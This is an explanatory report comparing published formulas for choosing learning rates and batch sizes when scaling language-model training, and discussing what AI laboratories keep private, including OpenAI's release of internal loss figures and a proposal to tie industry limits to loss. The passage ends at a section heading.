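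The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early pair of these formulas in January 2024, in its paper on the DeepSeek LLM models. Both depend only on the training compute, C:

learning rate = 0.3188 × C^−0.125

batch size in tokens = 0.292 × C^0.327

In March 2025, Li, Zheng and colleagues reprinted these formulas in *Predictable Scale* and proposed a replacement called Step Law. The group, based mainly at StepFun, another Chinese company, trained about 3,700 models on roughly 100 trillion tokens in total. This took nearly a million processor-hours, which the group valued at more than $1 million.

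The models behind the formula had 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 billion to 100 billion training tokens. The group tried learning rates from 0.0007 to 0.008 and batches from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens. For each N and D, the losses formed a smooth valley with a wide, flat floor. The group recorded the settings at the lowest point, took logarithms and fitted a power law by ordinary least squares:

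learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

Here N excludes the vocabulary parameters. The paper states in one sentence that the best learning rate rises with model size, but the exponent of N is negative, so the rate falls as N grows in the formula.

The group kept a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens out of the fit as a test. Its compute is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the two learning rates are

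- DeepSeek: 0.3188 × (6 × 10²⁰)^−0.125 ≈ 0.00081
- Step Law: 1.79 × (10⁹)^−0.713 × (10¹¹)^0.307 ≈ 0.0016

The table adds a model that uses the same compute but divides it differently, and one with the size and training data of Llama 2 7B.

| Parameters and tokens | Learning rate, DeepSeek | Learning rate, Step Law | Batch size, DeepSeek | Batch size, Step Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 100 billion | 0.00081 | 0.0016 | 1.8 million | 1.1 million |
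| 10 billion, 10 billion | 0.00081 | 0.00016 | 1.8 million | 0.3 million |
| 7 billion, 2 trillion | 0.00043 | 0.0010 | 9.2 million | 6.1 million |

DeepSeek's formulas give the same settings for the first two models because they depend only on C. Step Law gives the larger model a learning rate one-tenth that of the smaller. DeepSeek's rate is half of Step Law's for the smaller model and five times Step Law's for the larger.

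On the test model, Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09 percent above the lowest the group found by exhaustive search, compared with 0.93 percent for DeepSeek's. By Kaplan's compute law, training with DeepSeek's settings would need nearly a fifth more compute to reach the same loss as Step Law's.

The test favored Step Law, however, because Li and colleagues ran it with their own data and learning-rate schedule. Developers often end training at a tenth of the peak learning rate, but Li and colleagues always ended at 0.00001. They found that ending at a tenth of the peak makes a lower peak look best, because a high peak then leaves the rate too high at the end of training. The difference in schedules may therefore explain part of the gap between the two formulas.

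Li and colleagues call their law universal and "plug-and-play." In their tests, its settings gave a loss within 0.25 percent of the lowest on three other mixes of text, one of them more than half code, and within 0.5 percent on mixture-of-experts models with 16 different designs. But a learning rate can be some way from the best one and still give nearly the same loss, so the tests are better evidence that the formula is safe to use than that its coefficients are right everywhere.

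### Learning from badly chosen batch sizes

Step Law was expensive partly because each data point required a full search over batch sizes, of which the fit used only the best. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found a way to use the other runs too. He extended Chinchilla's formula for the loss by splitting the training data into the batch size, M, and the number of training steps, K:

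L = E + A/N^α + P/M^β + Q/K^γ

P and Q are fitted constants, and M × K = D. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch shrinks the third term but leaves fewer steps, which increases the fourth. Replacing K with D/M and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

βP/M^β = γQ/K^γ

Solving for the batch size gives

M = (βP/γQ)^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ))

The best batch size is a power of D and does not depend on N, as in Step Law. Substituting this batch size into the three-term law combines the last two terms into a single power of D, which recovers Chinchilla's formula.

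Schaipp, a researcher at the French institute Inria, fitted the law to the results of StepFun's runs. He left out the largest token budget for each model size to test predictions on it. He repeated the fit with only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each N and D, and compared it with a power law fitted directly to the best batch sizes. The last column applies each result to 2 trillion tokens.

| Fit | Data points | Best batch size | At 2 trillion tokens |
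|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law, as published | | 0.58 × D^0.571 | 6.1 million |
| Three-term law, all batch sizes | 246 | 0.67 × D^0.566 | 6.1 million |
| Three-term law, two batch sizes | 68 | 0.84 × D^0.555 | 5.6 million |
| Direct fit, all batch sizes | 246 | 6.29 × D^0.468 | 3.6 million |
| Direct fit, two batch sizes | 68 | 2,853 × D^0.210 | 1.1 million |

The three-term law recovered almost the same rule from 28 percent of the data, but not when the data included only one batch size for each N and D. Even with every batch size included, leaving out the largest token budgets changed the direct fit's exponent from 0.584 to 0.468, so Step Law's own coefficients depend heavily on its longest runs.

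The saving applies only to batch sizes, because each data point is the best result from several learning rates, and a developer still has to search over those. The fit to StepFun's runs also put the floor E at about zero, which is impossible for real text, and a second collection of runs gave quite different values for E, A and α. The law is more reliable for choosing a batch size than for forecasting the loss.

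Schaipp could improve on Step Law without repeating its million processor-hours because he had the results of the individual runs.

### Fitting compared with µTransfer

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares the fitting approach directly with µTransfer. The group, led from Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained mixture-of-experts models with a schedule that warms up the learning rate, holds it constant, and decays it at the end.

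A constant rate makes fitting cheaper, because one run supplies a usable loss at every training length. The group's procedure had four steps:

1. Train four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens each, at learning rates from 0.00008 to 0.002.
2. For each run, fit a power law with a floor to the loss as D grows, and extend it to 500 billion tokens.
3. For each N and D, fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate, and take its lowest point.
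4. Fit a power law to those lowest points.

The fitted learning rate was proportional to N^−0.22 × D^−0.35. The printed constant, 38.4588, is hard to use because it is probably meant for units other than plain parameters and tokens. In those plain units, the formula gives a rate of about 0.00002 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the lowest rate the group tried.

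For µTransfer, the group tuned the learning rate and initial weights on a model with 2 billion parameters. It added later researchers' rules for depth, weight decay, training length and mixture-of-experts layers. It then used both methods to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate gave better exam scores at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens of high-quality text with a declining rate, the 4-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

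| Exam | µTransfer | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 40.6% | 42.8% |

Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding layer, the output layer, the hidden layers and the router (which chooses the experts for each token). These rates did not work noticeably better than a single rate for the whole network. They suggest that newer designs need µP less because those designs normalize the vectors that attention compares. When the group calculated the attention values without this normalization, the values grew with width under the standard parametrization, as µP's inventors had warned.

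This is good evidence that a developer can train a modern mixture-of-experts model well without µP, but weaker evidence that fitting is better in general. The group compared one pair of models at each size, and random variation could explain some of a one- or two-point difference. The µTransfer runs also combined rules from several papers, any of which might have caused the lower scores. The fit used models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the 4-billion-parameter test was only a short extrapolation.

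### Laguna's formula

Poolside, a company that builds AI models for programming, used nearly the same procedure for Laguna XS.2, a commercial mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 33 billion parameters on each token (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). Training had been unstable for an earlier model, M.1, so the company paid particular attention to XS.2's hyperparameters.

Both models use Muon, a newer training algorithm that, unlike Adam, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Poolside trained four sizes of model at six learning rates and measured the loss at several token budgets up to 480 billion. It fitted the parabolas, discarded those too flat to have a clear lowest point, and got

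learning rate = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661

N is the number of parameters active on each token. The formula holds for batches of about 8 million tokens. For other sizes, the company multiplies the rate by the square root of the change in batch size. XS.2 used batches of 24 million tokens and about 30 trillion tokens in total:

- at a batch of 8 million tokens: 10^4.488 × (3 × 10⁹)^−0.4639 × (3 × 10¹³)^−0.2661 ≈ 0.00032
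- at a batch of 24 million tokens: 0.00032 × √3 ≈ 0.00055

Poolside chose a learning rate of 0.0005 to leave a small safety margin, and training went smoothly. This shows that the prediction was usable, but Poolside reports no full-size run at another rate, so nobody knows whether one would have done better. The prediction also extrapolated to about 60 times as many tokens as the longest runs used for the fit.

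### More data, higher or lower rate?

The published formulas disagree about how the best learning rate changes with training length. The table shows the effect of doubling N or D in each formula. DeepSeek and StepFun used larger batches for larger runs, while the other two groups kept the batch size fixed. The last column therefore uses Poolside's square-root rule to convert all four formulas to a fixed batch size.

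| Formula | Doubling parameters | Doubling tokens | Doubling tokens, fixed batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −8% | −8% | −18% |
| Step Law | −39% | +24% | +2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | −14% | −22% | −22% |
| Poolside | −27% | −17% | −17% |

At a fixed batch size, three of the formulas lower the best learning rate by about a fifth when the number of tokens doubles, while Step Law still shows no decrease. Much of the apparent conflict between the formulas therefore comes from the batch size, and the rest may come from the schedule, the data or the range of models.

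A small experiment with Muon supports the majority. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) tuned a learning rate on runs of 0.5 billion tokens, where it beat half that rate by 0.003 in loss. In longer runs, half the rate gave a lower loss with every random seed, by 0.008 to 0.012. A developer who copied the rate from the short runs without correcting for length would have chosen the worse of the two.

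The effect of model size is less settled. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the best learning rate by 81 percent under Step Law but by only 40 percent under the Shanghai group's formula. A developer who borrows an exponent instead of measuring it is therefore making a choice that greatly affects the learning rate.

### Yandex repeats the exercise

The Russian internet company Yandex described its attempt to fit such formulas in unusual detail in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active on each token. The company trained models with about 5 billion and 10 billion parameters on 100 billion to 600 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and number of training tokens, it fitted a surface to the loss as a function of learning rate and batch size, and found the surface's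 lowest point.

Yandex compared its result with Laguna's because, among the public reports it reviewed, only Laguna's gave an explicit formula for the best learning rate. Laguna's rate stayed constant for most of training, while Yandex lowered its own steadily, so Yandex doubled Laguna's figure as a rough correction. It warned that this was not a general conversion between schedules.

Yandex concluded that its own best learning rate was higher than the one from Laguna's formula, but this appears to depend on a mistake. The formula gives Yandex's figure of 0.00016 only if N is the model's total of 80 billion parameters, whereas Poolside defines N as active parameters. The table also includes the results for 3 billion active parameters. All results are for 17.5 trillion training tokens and batches of 33 million tokens.

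| Source of the prediction | Learning rate | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna's formula, as Yandex applied it | 0.00016 | 0.00032 |
| Laguna's formula with active parameters | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
| Yandex's fit, original validation data | 0.00051 | |
| Yandex's fit, revised validation data | 0.00082 ± 0.00021 | |

If N is counted as Poolside counts it, Laguna's formula gives a learning rate close to Yandex's final choice before the correction for schedule and nearly twice that choice after it. This reverses the comparison. Kaplan's results had been wrong because of how parameters were counted, and six years later an experienced laboratory evidently made a similar mistake, even though the formula's definition had been published.

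### Which text to measure the loss on

Yandex made two predictions for the same model that differ by 60 percent, changing only the text used to measure the loss. It first used documents held out from its training data, which is the usual practice. It then tested the prediction by training one model on 2 trillion tokens at the recommended settings and another with half the batch size and a correspondingly lower learning rate. If the recommended batch size had been right, halving it should not have helped.

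With smaller batches, the average test score rose from 63.98 to 64.44 percent. The model did significantly better on ten of 59 tests and significantly worse on one, with no clear difference on the other 48. Yandex did not correct for the number of tests, and about three would cross its significance threshold by chance. Ten improvements are more than chance would usually produce, but the average gain is small.

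The company then checked whether models with a lower loss also scored higher on a selected set of tests.

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with the ranking by test scores |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected code | 94% |
| Selected test material | 93% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |

If agreement means the share of pairs of models in the same order, the usual practice did slightly worse than chance. A plausible reason is that the models were so similar that their losses differed little, and the mix of text determined the order. The high figures are less impressive than they look, because Yandex chose its code datasets for their agreement with programming tests and also measured loss on test material. No single dataset was clearly best, so the company averaged the predictions from several of the strongest. The uncertainty of 0.00021 is the spread among those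 predictions.

### A loss spike that small models did not show

Yandex's preliminary run at a predicted learning rate became unstable. The outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers grew rapidly, and then the loss rose sharply. The company's smaller models had shown no signs of instability. A model with the full width but fewer layers reproduced the failure, so the engineers could study it with less compute.

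The engineers first suspected the learning rate, but looked for a way to keep it. Changing how the model assigned tokens to experts did not stop the instability. Clipping large values hurt test scores. Combining extra normalization with a new way of connecting layers worked but slowed training by about 5 percent. They finally added to the training objective a small penalty that grows when the layers' outputs contain very large positive values. This prevented the spike without slowing training or lowering scores, and Yandex trained the final model at the predicted learning rate of 0.00082.

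A lower learning rate might also have prevented the spike, but with somewhat worse performance. The formula could not have predicted the problem because it was fitted to models in which the problem did not occur.

### How much the settings were worth

To measure what each improvement contributed, Yandex trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. It started with an existing design and older data, then added its new data, its new architecture and the hyperparameters from its scaling laws, in that order.

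| Average score | Baseline | New data | New architecture | New hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.25 | 60.08 | 61.35 | 62.30 |
| Mathematics | 68.83 | 72.77 | 72.07 | 75.40 |
| Programming | 74.68 | 79.20 | 81.98 | 80.73 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic reasoning) | 53.35 | 55.75 | 59.05 | 58.05 |
| Overall | 63.03 | 66.95 | 68.61 | 69.12 |

The new data raised the overall score by 3.9 points, the architecture by 1.7 and the hyperparameters by 0.5. The new hyperparameters raised the mathematics score by 3.3 points but lowered the programming and MMLU-Pro scores by about a point each. Fitting them was a long exercise, and this 0.5-point overall gain was about as large as the gain from halving the batch size in the earlier test.

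Hyperparameters still matter, since bad settings could have ruined the model. But the baseline settings were already good enough to train a competitive one, and from that starting point better data helped nearly eight times as much as better-fitted hyperparameters. The order of the changes may affect each one's share of the improvement.

### Reusing the procedure

Zhou's group, Poolside and Yandex all ran their own experiments even though DeepSeek's formulas or Step Law had already been published. They had good reason to, because the coefficients depend on the training algorithm, the schedule, the batch size, the definition of N and the text used to measure the loss, and a developer's setup rarely matches the publisher's in all of these. Poolside tried its formula on Kimi K2, a much larger model from another company, and got a learning rate of 0.00035, while Kimi's developers had used 0.0002.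 Poolside called the comparison suggestive and did not claim that the formula would hold outside its own range.

A small developer can still reasonably start from a published formula. Loss changes little near the best settings, so moderate errors do little harm, and a few runs with learning rates above and below the predicted one would reveal a large error. New measurements are worthwhile before a run that uses a lot of compute. Poolside's six runs on its largest test model would have taken about 4 × 10²² operations if each reached 480 billion tokens. That is about 7 percent of the compute for XS.2 and less than 1 percent of that for M.1.

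The procedure is easier to reuse because its steps do not depend on one laboratory's data. A reader can copy the grid of runs, the parabolas and the final regression from any of these papers, and Schaipp has shown how to use fewer batch sizes. Developers must still use judgment, as Poolside did in deciding which parabolas were too flat to trust and Yandex did in deciding which text to measure the loss on. A developer who follows every published step on small models should also test the predicted learning rate on a shallow, full-width model before the final run, since that was the only low-compute test in which Yandex's instability appeared.

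## What laboratories keep private: OpenAI's loss figures from 2023 to 2026

Poolside published the learning-rate formula it had fitted, and Yandex found no other in the public reports it reviewed. The largest American developers disclose less than they used to. OpenAI published its fitted constants in Kaplan's 2020 paper, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a successful scaling-law forecast without giving the numbers behind it.

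### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI wanted to know GPT-4's final loss before it had paid for the whole training run. It trained a series of smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the power law with a floor, where c is the floor and the exponent b is negative. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any results from that run, and reported that the forecast predicted the final loss accurately. The company measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

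Even a hundred of the small runs, all at the largest size, would have used only 1 percent of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had to extrapolate a long way from them, though, and Mlodozeniec and Frei later found that equally good fits can differ widely at 300 times the compute of the largest run. They were comparing forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss. Forecasts of the loss itself differ much less because the curve is nearly flat at large scales, which makes OpenAI's success less surprising.

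OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems, and the company assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power law in compute:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

For this forecast, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

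### What the GPT-4 report left out

The report gives no values for a, b or c. It also omits the model's size and design, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI attributed these omissions to competition and the safety implications of such large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that he expected safety to become more important.

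The company may have revealed slightly more than it meant to. The report has a chart of loss against compute, with each model's compute shown as a fraction of GPT-4's. If x is that fraction and C₄ is GPT-4's compute, the first term of the law becomes

a(xC₄)^b = (aC₄^b) × x^b

The unknown C₄ changes only the constant in front, so a reader could estimate the exponent b and the floor c by measuring the points on the chart, much as Epoch AI recovered Chinchilla's losses. The reader would need C₄ to apply the resulting law to actual compute budgets.

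Outsiders have had to rely on leaks to estimate how many operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 processors for 90 to 100 days. Each processor can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If they ran at a third of that speed, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

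A rival could use this estimate and the chart to roughly reconstruct how the loss of OpenAI's models depended on compute. But the rival would not know how OpenAI divided the compute between parameters and tokens, which text it trained on, or how it set the learning rate. The fitted law forecast what OpenAI's methods would achieve, so it would have been of limited use to a developer without them.

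### Secrets worth $100 million

Anthropic has kept similar information private. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. He was warning about industrial espionage, especially by China, and wanted the US government to help AI companies protect themselves.

Amodei had described the value of such discoveries in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A discovery that lets a developer get the same result with half the compute has a "compute multiplier" of 2. He wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. In the formula for the loss, a multiplier m has the same effect as having m times the compute:

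L = E + A/(mC)^a

Multipliers compound if the discoveries work well together, so four multipliers of 1.2 would roughly halve the compute a developer needs. The figure of $100 million is also plausible for a large company, because a multiplier of only 1.1 would save about $90 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion.

If Amodei is right, some of the most valuable knowledge in the field can be written down in full, and only secrecy keeps rivals from using it. But he gave no example that outsiders could check, and his argument for government protection gave him a reason to stress the secrets' value. The few lines of code may also be worth much less to a company without the compute to use them or the experience to fit them into its own training code.

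Google has published more about scaling than Anthropic has, but it too became more cautious. In its 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google described scaling experiments but said it was withholding further details of the model's size and architecture. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could delay publication of strategic work on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources were current and former researchers, one of whom could not imagine the company now releasing the paper that introduced the transformer.

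Under a six-month delay, unlike permanent secrecy, a rival would eventually get the method, but perhaps only after Google had used it in a finished model. If DeepMind had held back the Chinchilla paper for the eleven months before LLaMA, other developers could not have used its result during that time.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released some of its previously private loss figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-invented µTransfer, published a chart of the company's internal losses since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times noted that leading laboratories usually guard such figures closely as trade secrets.

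Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. Pachocki reported its logarithm, which is simply the loss.

The test data is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of training. OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4 also used internal code, but Pachocki's post does not establish that the two samples are the same. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose because programmers repeat names and follow strict rules, which explains how the losses can be below 1 when Chinchilla's formula gives a floor of 1.69 for DeepMind's text. The two figures describe different data, so they can't be used to judge which model is better.

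A loss is easier to interpret as a probability. Since the loss is the average of −ln p, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token is e^−L:

- GPT-3.5: e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37
- GPT-4: e^−0.91 ≈ 0.40
- a recent model: e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47

The table adds the range in which Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
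|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These probabilities are geometric averages, and a model's predictions vary widely from one token to the next. A model that assigned a probability of 99 percent to nine out of ten correct tokens and 1 in 1,800 to the tenth would also have a loss of about 0.76.

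Small differences in loss also add up over a long text. The recent model's loss per token is 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, so its total loss over 1,000 tokens is 150 lower. The probability it gives the whole passage is therefore e^150 (about 10⁶⁵) times GPT-4's.

### What a rival can learn from the chart

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The timing is probably the most useful information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, observed that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. The loss falls sharply starting with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, and an unreleased model's loss is lower still.

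Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, especially on reasoning. But developers also had good reasons in those years to make their models smaller and cheaper to run. If OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss with a much smaller model, its pretraining methods had improved considerably even though the loss hardly changed.

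The recent fall in loss is evidence to competitors that better pretraining is still possible, which had been in doubt. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people took the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A rival deciding whether to spend more on pretraining now has evidence that OpenAI's latest attempts succeeded.

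In a footnote, Pachocki attributed the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work. He added that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Competitors can learn from this where OpenAI thinks its progress came from, but not what its researchers did.

The series does not reveal a scaling law because it gives losses without compute. Suppose two models follow the same law. The ratio of their compute is then

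C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a)

The losses of GPT-4 and the recent model give L₁ and L₂, but the floor E and the exponent a remain unknown. The next table uses invented values of E and a to show how much more compute the recent model would have needed in each case.

| Assumed floor, E | Extra compute if a = 0.05 | Extra compute if a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 115 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 9,000 times | 21 times |

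All four cases fit the published losses exactly, so a rival can't tell from the chart whether OpenAI increased its compute fivefold or several thousandfold. Outside estimates of compute would rule out some possibilities but would not be enough to measure the exponent, because OpenAI's methods also changed between the two models, and a better training method shifts the curve just as extra compute does. A rival would need the losses of several models trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. OpenAI had those losses in 2023 but did not publish them in full.

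The losses are even less useful as instructions, because they do not include the model size, number of tokens, learning rate or mix of training text. A competitor that could measure its own model in the same way could use them as a target, but it would have to work out how to reach it.

### Microsoft measures its own model

Microsoft was able to measure the loss of its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set. Mowshowitz reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced a loss of 0.819, which corresponds to a typical probability of 44 percent for the correct token. Suleyman compared the model with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has roughly the same loss. Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), so the two companies' numbers are directly comparable.

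Few other companies could have done the same. OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use its private test set and report the results, and Suleyman called this access a special case. The two companies have unusually close ties. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a license to its models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

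Microsoft has disclosed more about the model than OpenAI has about its own. According to Exame, a Microsoft model called MAI-Base-2, presumably the same one, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them on each token. The company trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days. These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute:

- processor-seconds: 16,000 × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁰
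- compute at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each: about 1.6 × 10²⁵
- compute at 10¹⁵ operations per second each: about 5.3 × 10²⁵

The speeds are assumptions, so the true value may lie outside this range. Outsiders can still pair Microsoft's loss figure with an approximate amount of compute. That gives them one point on a curve, and fitting a scaling law with a loss floor requires at least three.

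According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft also claimed that the model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, measured in floating-point operations. That would be a very large compute multiplier, but the comparison is Microsoft's own, and the range is so wide that the result evidently depends on what Microsoft measured. Competitors can learn from the claim what might be possible, but not how to achieve it.

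Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on an earlier model, describes how the company used a "scaling-focused framework" to make pretraining decisions. Microsoft therefore had its own way of testing pretraining improvements before it reported a result on OpenAI's data.

### Tokens, test data and other objections

Loss is averaged per token, so comparing laboratories that use different tokenizers would be misleading. Mowshowitz passed on a concern that this could affect comparisons even within OpenAI's own series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used the newer o200k, which has a larger vocabulary.

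With a tokenizer that produces 5 percent fewer tokens for the same text, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for this change, its models may have improved somewhat even where its chart is flat. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead. A byte is a unit of computer storage that does not depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. The conversion is

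bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

If tokens in OpenAI's test set averaged four bytes, Microsoft's loss of 0.819 would be 0.819/0.693/4, or about 0.30 bits per byte. Another laboratory could calculate bits per byte with its own tokenizer, so different tokenizers would not prevent a comparison, but the laboratories would still need to measure their models on the same text.

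Finding that text will be harder. Once a test set is public, developers may train on it by accident or on purpose, and a model that has memorized it will have a very low loss. If the test set stays private, its owner has to share it with competitors or ask them to hand over their models. A company's internal code may also favor its own models, because they are more likely to have trained on code in a similar style. Pachocki listed the differences in test sets and training data among the weaknesses of his proposal. He said he had reported the results on internal code because OpenAI relies on them most, and he expected developers could find ways to compare models if they agreed to be transparent.

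The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different doubt, that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted it had only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample could be unrepresentative, which is probably a bigger concern than random error, because testing every model on the same text cancels much of that error. For example, if later models were trained on more text about the particular tools in OpenAI's code, their loss would fall faster on that code than on code in general. Results on a second private codebase would help settle the question.

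Even a perfectly measured loss leaves out much of what a model can do. Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. For example, the loss figures are flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in that period.

The loss can also hide an important mistake. PYMNTS cited Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1 percent instead of 99 percent once in a 1,000-token program, its average loss rises by only 0.005, but the program may no longer work. This is a reason not to rank two similar models by loss alone, though it matters less when comparing models as far apart as GPT-4 and the one at 0.76.

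### Limits based on the loss

OpenAI said it published for safety reasons. Pachocki expects AI systems to take over more of the research on pretraining, and thinks this could produce a rush of fundamental advances as early as 2027. He doubts that research on monitoring and controlling the models would advance as quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal.

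Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond a level set by perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible condition is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

A developer that used compute more efficiently could keep improving its models while staying below a limit on compute, but it would still reach a limit on loss. An employee of the evaluation group METR, who posts under the name Tenobrus and was speaking personally, argued that much of the recent acceleration came from such efficiency gains.

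Choosing the level would be difficult. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, but Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. That range includes ln 2 (about 0.693), the loss at which a model's typical probability for the correct token is one half. There is no obvious reason for abilities to change at that point, and he does not suggest one.

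The choice is even harder because the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.50, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the remaining avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement removes 55 percent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so steps of equal size on the chart may have larger effects as the loss falls.

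It is also uncertain how much the loss itself explains. Mowshowitz accepted Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but pointed out that many things improve together from one model to the next. A model with a lower loss usually also has better post-training and more compute for reasoning. No experiment in the published series changes only the loss, so the series is stronger evidence for using the loss as a warning sign than for a particular threshold.

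### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google published similar figures in the days after the post, according to the available coverage. Mowshowitz called on both to do so. He thought that even figures that couldn't be compared between companies would be useful at first, because they would show how fast each company's models were improving.

Anthropic may have had a legal reason for its silence. It had recently gone public, and Mowshowitz noted that it was in a quiet period, when securities law restricts what a company can say, until December 14. If it published an important figure missing from its registration statement, investors might ask why it had left the figure out and perhaps sue. This is his explanation, not Anthropic's. He also reported that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capabilities to a measure such as perplexity, but had not named a specific alternative.

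Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspected that Anthropic had already given METR equivalent figures for a report whose public version is redacted, though he said he had no inside information. He also argued that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, because OpenAI chose to publish its own.

Calvin's argument is reasonable for a series of loss figures given without the compute used, since these show a company's progress but no usable method. It doesn't apply to the coefficients of a scaling law or to the discoveries that Amodei valued at $100 million. OpenAI kept those private in both 2023 and 2026.

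## How much private know-how is worth: a study of 809 models

Outsiders can't inspect the private methods that Amodei valued at $100 million, so they have to look for the methods' effects. If a developer's models regularly score higher than rivals' models trained with the same compute, the developer is probably doing something better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for such advantages in 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They concluded that private know-how is real but contributes much less to the best models than compute does.

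### One equation for 809 exam scores

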